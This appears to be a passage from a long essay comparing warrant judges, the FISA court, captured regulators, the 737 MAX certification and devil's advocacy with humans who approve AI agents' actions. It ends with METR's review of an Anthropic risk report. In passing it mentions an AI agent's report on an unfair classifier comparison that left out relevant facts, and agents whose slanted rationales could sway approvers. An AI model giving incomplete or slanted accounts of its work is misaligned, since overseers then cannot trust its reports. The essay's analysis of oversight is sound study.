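Judges deal with the same officers repeatedly, so they could come to adopt the officers' outlook. A 1979 report on Virginia's courts quoted the view that the police know the facts best and that the magistrate "should generally issue the warrant". This is a policy of deference, but the quotation doesn't show whether working with the police produced it.

The evidence of drift in Utah is weak. Each additional year on the bench was associated with about 13 seconds less per review. The researchers suggest that experienced judges may read more efficiently, or may give warrants too little attention after seeing many similar ones. Across all applications, longer-serving judges were not clearly more likely to approve.

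The odds of approval were about 0.7 times as high for former prosecutors as for other judges. This fits poorly with cultural capture, since former prosecutors might be expected to share the outlook of the police. They may know where the weaknesses in a warrant are because they have prepared warrants themselves. The study compared different judges over three years and did not test whether any individual judge's standards had changed.

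Judges also get little information that could correct a mistaken standard. De Figueiredo and colleagues believe that judges rarely learn whether a search found anything. Defendants can ask a court to exclude evidence from an unlawful search, but this seldom exposes a judge's error. In a study of 7,500 cases in nine counties, defendants asked courts to exclude physical evidence in under 5% of cases and succeeded in 0.69%.

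Officers file a list of what they seize, so a court could show each judge how often the searches she approved found nothing. Many would find nothing even if she correctly applied a standard of 45%. But a judge whose searches found nothing far more often than her colleagues' on similar cases would have reason to think she was too trusting. The researchers also suggest that a second judge review random samples of decisions, which would supply part of the missing standard. Either measure would be easier for a company that uses AI agents, since it can keep every refused draft and record what each approved action did.

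### A document behind every claim

A slower reading would have caught the mistake about the iPhone, but it can't expose a plausible lie, because a judge who sees only the affidavit has nothing to check it against. According to de Figueiredo and colleagues, later investigations showed that officers had lied to get the warrant for the 2020 raid in which police killed Breonna Taylor.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court authorises secret searches and surveillance of people suspected of acting for foreign powers, and it too normally hears only the government. Its targets generally have no later chance to challenge an order, unlike many targets of ordinary warrants. The FBI has a procedure meant to catch false statements before they reach the court. Applications pass through FBI supervisors and lawyers and the Justice Department, and the court usually receives an advance copy and may ask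 questions before the final version. Weak requests can therefore be improved or dropped at several stages before the formal decision, which makes the court's approval rate even harder to interpret than Utah's.

The FBI introduced the Woods Procedures in 2001 after the court complained of errors in 75 applications. The agent on the case must compile a "Woods File" containing a document to support every factual claim in the application. If the application relies on an informant, the agent must check how it describes the informant's reliability with someone such as the informant's handling agent. A supervisor then checks the file and signs a form confirming that it supports every claim. When the FBI asks to renew an order, the agent must re-verify the old claims.

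The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) covers 29 court-approved applications from eight field offices. The FBI could not find the original file for four of them, and the auditors found apparent errors or poorly supported claims in each of the other 25. After its own checks, the Justice Department notified the court of 209 errors in 27 of the 29 applications. The auditors had raised concerns about 162 of these errors, and FBI lawyers found the rest when they rechecked the applications.

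The department judged four errors material, meaning that they could have influenced the court's decision on probable cause:

- An application reported that the target had expressed support for an organisation, but left out evidence that he or she had said so to provoke the police.
- Another described the target as supporting a particular group, when the file showed support for a cause.
- One stated that the target was using a financial account as of a certain date, although some of the evidence was several years older.
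- One omitted the required statement about the reliability of an informant.

Of the other 205 errors, 93 were departures from the source document, 42 were wrong dates and 38 were typing errors. In 17 cases the FBI could find no supporting document anywhere, and in 15 the application named the wrong source of information. Some of these "non-material" errors look fairly serious. One application stated that the target had returned from a country that worried counterintelligence officials, but the file showed that the target had returned from a different continent.

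The department reviewed its own applications and concluded that none of the 209 errors had undermined a finding of probable cause. The auditors took no position on whether it was right. They had chosen the 29 applications by judgement rather than at random, so the average of about seven errors per application may not hold for the thousands of others.

The auditors found another 209 claims for which the Woods File lacked adequate documents, although the FBI later found support elsewhere. An inventory of more than 7,000 applications found at least 183 missing or incomplete files, including the four from the sample. A claim can be true without a document in the file, but a supervisor who certifies it without one has not checked it as the procedure requires, so requiring a signature did not ensure a careful check. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General also found that the files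 generally contained no evidence of how thoroughly supervisors had reviewed them.

In an earlier report, from 2019, the inspector general examined four applications to monitor a single American. They relied partly on information from Christopher Steele, an FBI source, and overstated how far the FBI had corroborated his earlier reports. The agent who handled Steele could have caught the overstatement. The procedures required someone to show him the description, but no one did, and he said he would not have approved it.

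Even a perfect Woods File would not guarantee a fair application, because the procedure checks the agent's claims, not the facts the agent leaves out. A supervisor may notice missing context if it appears in a supporting document, as with the remarks meant to provoke the police, but she can't notice evidence that nobody put in the file. Codex's report on its unfair classifier comparison had the same gap. In May 2020 Justice Department lawyers began separate reviews of a sample of applications to look for missing relevant information. Officials described these reviews as slow but useful.

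### Outside lawyers in the surveillance court

Former judges of the surveillance court disagreed about whether it needed someone to argue against the government. James Robertson, a former member, told a federal oversight board in 2013 that a judge needs to hear both sides of a case. John Bates, who had been its presiding judge, warned Congress in 2014 that an advocate would be little help with the facts of ordinary applications, because the advocate could not speak to the target or investigate independently.

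Congress provided for limited opposition in the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. The court must appoint an outside lawyer, called an amicus curiae, when an application raises a new or significant question of law, unless it finds the appointment inappropriate, and it may appoint one in other cases. Amici therefore mostly deal with questions of law. The Woods errors were factual, and an amicus who read only the application could not have found most of them because the conflicting evidence was in the FBI's files.

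An amicus can also examine the procedure itself. After the inspector general's 2019 report, the court appointed David Kris, a former head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, to assess the FBI's planned reforms. Kris told the court that the reforms were insufficient.

Goitein (2026), in testimony for the Brennan Center, a legal institute critical of the surveillance programme, argues that the court still hears only the government in too many cases. She says a 2024 law made this worse by limiting the issues amici may address and favouring former government staff when they are selected. The law also expanded outside review in some respects. It generally requires an amicus when the court reviews the government's yearly plans for surveillance under Section 702, which targets foreigners abroad without a separate order for each person. When the government applies to monitor an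 individual American, the law requires the court to designate lawyers to give the judge a written analysis of the evidence and any serious weaknesses. That analysis comes close to a counter-memo, but outsiders can't easily judge its effect because the applications are secret.

The future of the amicus requirement for Section 702 is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the programme's legal basis lapsed on 12 June 2026, but that surveillance can continue under a one-year authorisation the court reportedly gave in March. As of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to include a renewal in its annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). A Senate bill published on the US government's govinfo website has sections on accuracy procedures and on the appointment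 of amici and their access to information, but it is only a proposal.

If Congress does not renew the programme, the government will generally have to apply for an order against each target once the current authorisation expires. The court would then have no new yearly plans for an amicus to review. The lawyers who analyse applications against Americans would not analyse these applications, because Section 702's targets are foreigners. The judge would again hear only the government, unless a case raised a significant legal question or she chose to appoint an amicus.

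## Regulators that depend on the firms they oversee

Unlike a judge, who considers one warrant at a time, a regulatory agency may deal with the same few firms for decades. It often relies on them for data, explanations of how their products work, and experienced staff. Scholars have argued for more than fifty years about whether this dependence leads agencies to serve industry's interests, and what evidence would show it.

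### From buying regulation to believing in it

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries seek regulation because the state has a power to coerce that firms lack. Because newcomers can claim a share of any subsidy, an industry usually prefers rules that keep them out. Stigler noted that the board that licensed American airlines had not let a new major carrier start since 1938. He concluded that "as a rule" an industry acquires its regulation, which then operates mainly for its benefit.

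Some of Stigler's evidence came from the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits were stricter in states where rail freight travelled short distances, where trucks competed most with railways. He took this as a sign of the railways' influence. But Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that freight may travel further in thinly populated states, where heavy trucks also endanger fewer people. A regulator who cared only about the public could have set the same limits.

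In Stigler's theory, officials respond to votes and money. Kwak tried to explain why American bank regulators sided with banks for two decades before the 2008 financial crisis, even though many of them seem to have sincerely believed that freer markets helped the public. The arguments for that belief were plausible but contested, and he proposes that three kinds of influence made officials more willing to accept them.

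One source of capture is group identification. In experiments, people give more money to members of their own group even when the researchers formed the groups arbitrarily. Kwak describes a 2010 visit to a large financial institution by staff setting up a new consumer protection agency. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied. The person worked for the institution's existing regulator, which kept staff on site.

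Status is another source of influence. In one experiment, people offered more money to "stars" of a trivia quiz, although the researchers had in effect chosen the stars at random. People also copy those they look up to, especially when they can't easily learn something for themselves. Before the crisis, finance had wealth, glamour and several Nobel laureates on its side.

Relationships matter because people care what others think of them, especially those who can watch them and whom they will meet again. A study of supermarket cashiers found that a cashier's productivity depended on the productivity of the colleagues directly behind her, who could see her work, but not if their shifts rarely overlapped with hers.

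Kwak expects these influences to be strongest on technical questions that an official can't settle on the merits, because she then relies on her impression of the speaker. He also thinks they are harder to undo than bribery, because a corrupt official will switch sides for a better offer, while one who has absorbed an industry's outlook can't easily identify where her beliefs came from.

In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) admits that cultural capture, in which regulators come to sympathize with the firms they oversee, is usually impossible to prove. Even his best example is ambiguous. When the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, investigated the bank Goldman Sachs, James Kidney, a lawyer at the agency, wanted to pursue senior executives. The head of the team investigating complex mortgage securities disagreed, and in an email he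 described the kind of people the agency charged as "good people who have done one bad thing". Kwak reads this as sympathy for people like oneself, but he concedes that the agency might have lost the wider case, which would be a legitimate reason not to bring it. The email also doesn't show whether dealing with Wall Street had produced the sympathy.

### Rules that reward volume

Wagner describes a mechanism of capture that does not require regulators to sympathize with the firms they oversee. She traces it to 1970s reforms meant to open American agencies to the public. Congress required agencies to take account of all interested parties, and courts let more groups challenge new rules. But nobody required participants to sort or shorten what they submitted, an omission Wagner calls "filter failure".

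Well-funded participants in rulemaking gain by adding technical arguments, even when the additions make their case harder to understand, because opponents have to pay someone to answer each one. Letters, meetings, formal comments, petitions and appeals accumulate over the life of a rule. When poorer groups drop out, the agency loses the people most likely to point out which material is irrelevant, so the record becomes even harder to digest.

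Wagner suggests that courts should base their deference to an agency on how vigorous and balanced the participation was rather than on how reasonable the result looks. She would also give agency experts an early chance to develop rules without pressure from interest groups. Her argument is mainly about the Environmental Protection Agency's rules on pollution and toxic substances. She expects the problem to be worst in technical fields like these, where public interest groups struggle to get the attention of donors and the press.

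### Dutch supervisors and the sector they came from

Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head*, tried to measure group identification in individual officials. They sent an anonymous survey to everyone who supervised financial firms at the Dutch central bank and the Dutch financial markets authority, and analysed 254 replies, but did not report a response rate. On average, respondents had worked in finance for almost five years before joining their agency and had been supervisors for about six.

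Six questions measured identification with the financial sector, for example whether criticism of the sector felt like a personal insult. The average score was 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 7. To measure performance, the researchers asked respondents how their boss would rate their work, hoping to reduce self-flattery. The average was 6.1 out of 7. Because the survey was anonymous, nobody could compare these answers with the bosses' real opinions. The answers correlated only weakly (0.17) with the formal appraisals respondents reported.

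Supervisors who had spent longer in finance identified with it slightly more. The correlation was 0.17, so years in finance accounted for about 3% of the variation in how strongly they identified with it.

The link between identification and performance is less straightforward. The simple correlation was −0.05, which is close to nothing. Veltrop and de Haan report a stronger association of −0.17 after adjusting for several other factors, of which professional identity matters most. This is how strongly someone identifies with being a supervisor. People who identified with the sector also tended to identify with their profession (a correlation of 0.40), and those with a strong professional identity rated their performance higher (0.22). Adjusting for professional identity alone gives almost the whole reported effect:

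(−0.05 − 0.40 × 0.22) / (1 − 0.40²) = −0.16.

Supervisors closer to the sector rated their performance somewhat lower than those with equally strong professional identities who were less close to it, but across the whole sample there was hardly any difference.

Professional identity also seemed to protect supervisors. The published coefficients imply that among supervisors whose professional identity was one standard deviation weaker than average, each additional standard deviation of identification with the sector was associated with performance about 0.37 standard deviations lower. Among those whose professional identity was one standard deviation stronger than average, the difference was only about 0.03. Veltrop and de Haan recommend strengthening professional identity through training courses and professional groups.

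A survey taken at one moment can't show what caused these associations. Working in finance may lead people to identify with it, but people who already admired finance may have been more likely to work there. A supervisor who gets poor appraisals might also start to feel closer to the industry than to the agency. Veltrop and de Haan try to rule out such explanations with a method that assumes years in finance affect performance only through identification, which is doubtful because those years also provide expertise.

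Another weakness is that the performance questions measured whether people completed their assigned duties, and a supervisor who is too lenient with banks may still complete every duty on time.

The survey also provides slight evidence about drift. Veltrop and de Haan write that identification did not depend on how long someone had been a supervisor, and they see this as a reason to doubt that rotating staff would help. However, their regression shows a small but statistically significant positive association (0.14) between the two. Even this association comes from comparing different people, and it may exist because those who disliked the industry left.

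### What the regulator knew about the 737 MAX

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a false sensor reading caused software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in 2017, relying heavily on Boeing's own staff. American law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to check compliance on the agency's behalf. The manufacturer still pays them, much as companies pay their own auditors.

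Before certification, a manufacturer writes plans for showing that each part of the design meets the rules. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to a 2020 report by the Department of Transportation's inspector general.

Boeing at first presented MCAS to the FAA as a modification of an existing system that would operate only in rare conditions. In 2016 it changed the design, and MCAS could now act at low speed, move the horizontal tail about four times as far, and respond to a single faulty sensor. The inspector general found that Boeing submitted no certification documents detailing this change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training said they did not, and their understanding of MCAS was based on the earlier design.

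The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes another omission in its final report of September 2020. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result catastrophic. Official guidance was based on pilots responding within four seconds. At least four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA.

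The FAA also agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of a million dollars per aircraft if Southwest's pilots needed simulator training, so it had a commercial reason to keep training requirements low. In January 2021 Boeing admitted, in an agreement with the Justice Department, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of the two, and a jury later acquitted him.

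The FAA's lack of information explains much of what went wrong. In 2019 a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate. An official who knows too little about a design can approve a dangerous one without adopting the manufacturer's outlook.

Two other episodes are harder to explain this way. The House committee reports that FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's specialists, who wanted better protection for the rudder cables in case an engine broke apart. After the first MAX crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash followed about three months later.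 Officials may have come to share Boeing's view of acceptable risk. They may also have feared the disruption of grounding the aircraft, or expected the fix to arrive in time.

The FAA allowed the 737 MAX to return to service in November 2020. MCAS now compares two sensors, activates only once each time they detect a problem, and can't overpower the pilots. Pilots must also train in a simulator. A law passed the next month requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that moves the flight controls without the pilot's input. Under the law, the FAA can't delegate approval of critical design features until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. The law also requires the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and forbids companies to interfere with these employees' work.

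### Favourable treatment without capture

The strict definition of capture requires an industry to deliberately move policy away from the public interest. The evidence of intent is unusually strong for the 737 MAX, because Boeing admitted that its employees had deceived the regulator. But deception can explain one mistaken approval without any lasting change in the agency.

Most allegations of capture rest on weaker evidence. Carpenter and Moss (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, call the field's standards of evidence "rather low" because scholars often infer capture from a decision that suited an industry. That inference is weak, since every decision suits somebody. In 1927, for example, the American radio regulator refused to open more frequencies to broadcasting, which protected existing stations from competition. Later writers treated this as a classic case of capture, but Moss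 and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, cite historical research that found no sign of improper influence by the stations. Listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision.

Even rules that benefit the public on balance can favour large firms. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's observation that established drug companies can afford to prove a drug safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can.

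In *Protection without Capture*, Carpenter (2004) shows mathematically that an unbiased regulator will still treat some firms better than others. In his model, the regulator watches test results arrive over time and decides when to approve a product. Because approval is hard to reverse, waiting has value as long as the regulator is still learning. She has less left to learn about a firm that has submitted many products, so she approves its next one sooner. This can happen even if the firm's safety record is worse than average.

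A simplified example shows why. Suppose that approving a product brings a benefit of 7, minus the harm it does. The regulator knows from experience that an established firm's product will do harm of 6. A new firm's product is equally likely to do harm of 1 or 9, so its average harm is only 5. A further test, costing 0.5, would reveal which.

| Product | Approve now | Test first, then approve only if the benefit exceeds the harm |
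|---|---|---|
| Established firm | 7 − 6 = 1 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| New firm | 7 − 5 = 2 | (½ × 6) + (½ × 0) − 0.5 = 2.5 |

The regulator's best choice is to approve the established firm's product immediately and delay the new firm's, even though the new firm's product is safer on average. An outsider who saw only the waiting times might suspect that the established firm had captured the regulator.

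The same reasoning could explain, without capture, why maintainers readily merge performance fixes from agents with a long record in their repository. But in Carpenter's model, the regulator learns from tests of the product. A maintainer who relied on the agent's own measurements when she merged the earlier fixes has learned much less from them than she thinks.

Technical complexity can also lead to behaviour that looks like capture. Moss and Carpenter describe work by Nolan McCarty on regulators who favour an industry because they need its specialised information. Such regulation may still serve the public better than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated. Moss and Carpenter suspect that weak capture affects most regulation but strong capture is rare.

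### Which parallels hold for AI agents

An AI agent can't trade favours as Stigler's industries do, but its developer might. A company that sells a coding agent often also designs the approval screen and decides which actions need consent by default. Customers want work to go quickly, so the company has a commercial reason to ask them for fewer approvals. A bank would have a similar opportunity to shape its own oversight if it designed its examiners' forms.

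The pressure of personal relationships largely disappears, since an approver has no reason to worry that an agent will think less of her for refusing. Whether group identification has an equivalent is less clear, but the Dutch survey suggests a possible one. An approver who also uses the agent for her own work resembles a supervisor who used to work at a bank, and she may come to see the agent's habits as normal. If professional identity protects supervisors, it might also protect her. One possible example is the developer, interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues, who read every line because coworkers were counting on it. An interview and a correlation are weak evidence, but an organisation could test the idea by comparing approvers who are personally answerable for a system with those who are not.

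Status has better support, since human answers in Glickman and Sharot's experiment had more influence when they were labeled as an AI's. Status can carry over from one field to another. Kwak mentions three football stars who used their fame to raise money for hedge funds, which then collapsed. Likewise, people may trust an agent too much about a company's backups because it writes excellent code, though it may have very little information about the backups. The influence of status will probably grow as agents improve, and some of the extra deference will be justified.

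Information capture is a greater danger with agents because they produce text so easily, but it is also easier to prevent, since no law obliges an approver to consider everything an agent writes. The approver's organisation can add the filter that Wagner found missing, for instance by limiting the length of rationales. It can also have the approver examine the change before reading any account of it, much as Wagner would let agency experts start work before interest groups get involved.

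Letting an AI agent write a change, test it and report the results closely resembles the delegation that failed with the 737 MAX. The agent does the work of both Boeing's designers and the employees who checked the design for the FAA. Unlike the agent, those employees had legal duties and professional reputations to protect. Approvers who read an agent's plan but don't check the work that follows also risk repeating the mistake made with MCAS, because the design can change after they read the plan.

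An approver has one advantage over the FAA. The FAA depended on Boeing to disclose internal tests, but a company can record everything its agents do, so the record should include any test with an alarming result. Someone still has to notice that result, and even AI monitors with a complete record often missed the important parts.

Approvers lack some of the defences that protect regulators from capture. Moss and Carpenter think courts, the press and public comment help keep most capture weak. Few of these operate inside a company, where an approval may never attract attention unless something breaks. Their view that strong capture is rare among regulators therefore offers little reassurance about approvers.

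This problem is worse when a single AI model writes rationales for thousands of approvers in different organisations. A regulator may hear competing accounts because firms in an industry often disagree, but if the model habitually treats rollback plans as a formality, all of those approvers will read the same slant. Two approvers who compare their impressions may agree only because the same model informed them both.

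## Appointed critics and counter-memos in practice

Organisations that worry about one-sided advice often appoint someone to argue the other side. The practice is called devil's advocacy, after the official who once argued against candidates for sainthood in the Catholic Church. A counter-memo gives an approver the opposing case in writing, and either a colleague or a second AI system can write it.

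### Assigned and sincere dissent

Since the 1970s, researchers have compared three ways of advising people on a business problem. In the "expert" approach, people receive one recommendation and the assumptions behind it, much as an approver receives a rationale. Devil's advocacy adds a critique of the recommendation, while dialectical inquiry adds a rival plan built on opposite assumptions.

Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, say earlier research showed that devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both improve group performance over the expert approach. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of such experiments gave firmer support to devil's advocacy. This is convenient for approvers, because a critique takes less work than the complete alternative that dialectical inquiry requires. But the experiments mostly scored the quality of plans and predictions, so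 they don't show how many bad proposals a critique stops or how many good ones it blocks.

Assigned critics also do worse than people who really disagree. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere minority with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group either did not know the advocate's real opinion, knew that it matched the assigned position, or knew that it contradicted it. The sincere minority led to more and better solutions than any of the three. In an earlier study, people who heard a devil's advocate mainly thought of further support for their original view, which may explain the difference.

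Surprisingly, the advocate whose real opinion matched the role also did worse. Perhaps people discount an objection once they know the speaker was told to make it, even if the speaker believes it. An approver might discount an AI critic's memo for the same reason.

An assigned critic may also help only when group members already disagree. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) examined escalation, the tendency to persist with a losing course of action. Participants first chose individually how to divide money between two alternatives, then made a series of decisions in groups of three. Escalation fell in groups that had both a devil's advocate and members who had started with different preferences. The devil's advocate role may have made it easier to voice existing doubts.

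Disagreement can help even when nobody has the right answer. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, gave the members of three-person groups different facts about four job candidates, so that each group could identify the best one only by combining those facts. Groups that agreed on a wrong candidate beforehand hardly ever found the best one. Groups that disagreed did better, even if every member had started with a wrong choice, mainly because they discussed the facts more thoroughly. This benefit requires members who know different things, so a critic needs information beyond the agent's rationale to provide it.

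*Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview in Behavioral Scientist, recommends spending several days writing out why a decision is wrong and then answering questions about it, and describes this as about as close to real dissent as a procedure can get. This is an expert's opinion rather than an experimental result, and the benefit it describes is broader thinking in the person who does the writing. The experiments by Koriat and colleagues similarly found an improvement in people who wrote objections to their own answers. An approver who reads an AI-written memo gets the objections without the exercise of writing them.

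### AI systems as critics

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), Chiang and colleagues gave groups an AI model's recommendations and added a language model as a critic. The critic challenged either the recommendation or the group's majority opinion, and it either took part in the discussion or only posted its objections. The researchers found signs that groups relied on the recommendations more appropriately when the critic challenged the recommendation. The critics did not make the task seem much harder to participants.

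A larger body of evidence concerns flaws in computer code. OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes a model trained to criticise code written by another model. Contractors inserted bugs into the code and described them, so that the researchers could reward the critic for finding known flaws. The critic caught more of these bugs than paid human reviewers did. For naturally occurring model mistakes, people preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The critic also reported problems that did not exist. Reviewers who worked with it reported fewer of these than the critic did alone, and caught about as many real bugs.

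This result supports the idea, raised by Tirole's argument about paying for evidence, that developers can reward a model directly for finding faults. It also gives the human reviewer the definite job of rejecting false alarms. But the contractors' main task was finding bugs in code, and an approver with forty requests waiting may reject the real alarms too.

AI systems have also criticised human reviewers' work. At a machine-learning conference in 2025, researchers randomly selected more than 20,000 reviews of submitted papers to receive comments from an AI system, which pointed out vague remarks and possible misunderstandings. *Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?* (2025) reports that 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews. They added 80 words on average, and researchers who didn't know which version was which judged the revised reviews more informative. Better-written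 reviews do not necessarily lead to better decisions. Ballou found that auditors who had to write review notes were more likely to accept a client's mistaken explanation.

### Two units that had to disagree

Intelligence agencies have tried for decades to build disagreement into their work. In 1976 the director of the CIA, George H. W. Bush, let panels of outside experts challenge the agency's estimates of Soviet forces. The best-known panel, usually called Team B, studied Soviet strategic aims under the historian Richard Pipes. Its report acknowledged that its members had been chosen because they took "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agency did.

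Team B had access to secret evidence and no stake in the agency's estimates. Some of its criticism of the agency's methods had merit, such as its argument that analysts too readily assumed Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. But Team B's own estimates were often too high. The political scientist Anne Hessing Cahn later pointed out that it had expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, when the real number was 235.

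Team B's treatment of missing evidence was worse. It found no sign that the Soviet Union had a working way to detect submarines without listening for them, and suggested that this might mean the Soviets had secretly deployed one. An approver has reason to be suspicious of missing test results, but that reasoning fails when nobody would expect to see evidence whether or not the critic's theory is true, because then no observation could count against it.

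A 1989 CIA review concluded that the agency's yearly estimates from 1974 to 1986 had substantially overstated the Soviet threat. Team B can't have caused all of that error, because some of it came earlier. But a critic who errs in the same direction as the author makes the final judgement worse, and Team B had no appointed critic to check its work.

After the 1973 war, Israeli military intelligence set up a small permanent department to write assessments that contradicted its own. Egypt and Syria had attacked by surprise that October, although the service had plenty of signs that they were preparing for war. Its analysts had believed that Egypt would not attack until it had better long-range aircraft, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. The department's nickname, *ipcha mistabra*, is an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly that the opposite is more likely. Yosef Kuperwasser, a former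 head of the service's research division, wrote in 2007 that experienced officers staffed the department and that its papers went directly to the head of military intelligence and other senior decision-makers.

The department still existed on 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked and the service was again taken by surprise. This shows that a permanent critic with access to the people in charge is not enough to prevent the kind of failure that led to its creation. One failure doesn't prove the department useless, and outsiders can't count the mistakes it has prevented because most of its work is secret.

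A critic who must always object has a particular difficulty. Suppose 5% of proposals are unsound. If the critic objects to every one, the existence of an objection tells the approver nothing, and she has to judge its content unaided. Now suppose the critic may agree, and objects to 70% of unsound proposals and 10% of sound ones. An objection then raises the chance that a proposal is unsound from 5% to

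(0.05 × 0.7) / (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 27%,

and agreement lowers it to 1.7%. An approver who sees this critic object has a good reason to stop and look, even before she understands the objection. This may be part of what makes sincere dissent more effective, because a sincere dissenter could have agreed.

### Regulatory contrarians

In *Regulatory Contrarians* (2011), the legal scholars Brett McDonnell and Daniel Schwarcz describe officials attached to an agency who have a duty to criticise it and suggest changes. These "contrarians" have access to the agency's work and some independence from its leaders. They can try to persuade the agency but have no power to make or veto its decisions. McDonnell and Schwarcz hoped that contrarians would help financial regulators notice when their assumptions had become outdated. Contrarians are therefore a possible remedy for cultural capture as well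 as for missing information.

US law protects one such critic, the National Taxpayer Advocate, who works inside the tax agency. The advocate must report directly to Congress each year on the most serious problems taxpayers face, and neither the agency nor the Treasury may review the report first. The agency can reject the advocate's recommendations, but it must respond to them formally within three months.

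The surveillance court's outside lawyers have a similar role, but a contrarian works inside the agency all year and can choose a subject that nobody has raised. However, an official who spends years among the people she criticises may come to share their outlook, and if Kwak is right about relationships, she may also soften her criticism of colleagues she meets every day.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

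Anthropic publishes risk reports that argue its models are acceptably safe. Readers of these reports are much like approvers, because the company that wants to keep developing the models chooses the evidence and writes the explanation. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared one of these reports with Anthropic's private data.

In its 186-page August report, Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less conviction than before, because the models had outgrown its best tests, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

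The private version was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), that version's central estimate was just under two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But the private version also said that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in that version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

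This is purely a matter of framing, since 1.97 is less than two and the public statement was accurate. Someone who checked the sentence against the indicator would have found no error. To object, a critic had to see the private figures and notice how close they were to the threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low as of 15 July. But METR considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and read the evidence as showing that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). In a securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold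 for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The filing came five days after METR published its review, but this doesn't show that METR's criticism caused it.

METR also made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate, for well-specified tasks, was about twice the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times that rate. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

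The two "factors of two" have different baselines. Anthropic's August statement compared the pace of its research with what it would be without AI, while METR compared recent progress with past progress. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then progress without AI would be 1.2 times the old rate, and AI makes it 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7 times, as fast. METR's main estimate is therefore compatible with Anthropic's August statement. The disagreement was about how the report described its uncertainty, and whether it should have treated the warning threshold as possibly crossed.

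### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR had far more access than most outside critics. Bot Mutiny describes eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The data included scores for unreleased models, but according to Brinsa, METR neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

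Anthropic still controlled some of what METR could examine. Midway through the review, Anthropic withdrew from a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion. If the subject of a review can remove questions from it, the critic's memo may be accurate but omit the most important issue.

Anthropic could also redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could share its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could disclose that redactions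 had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

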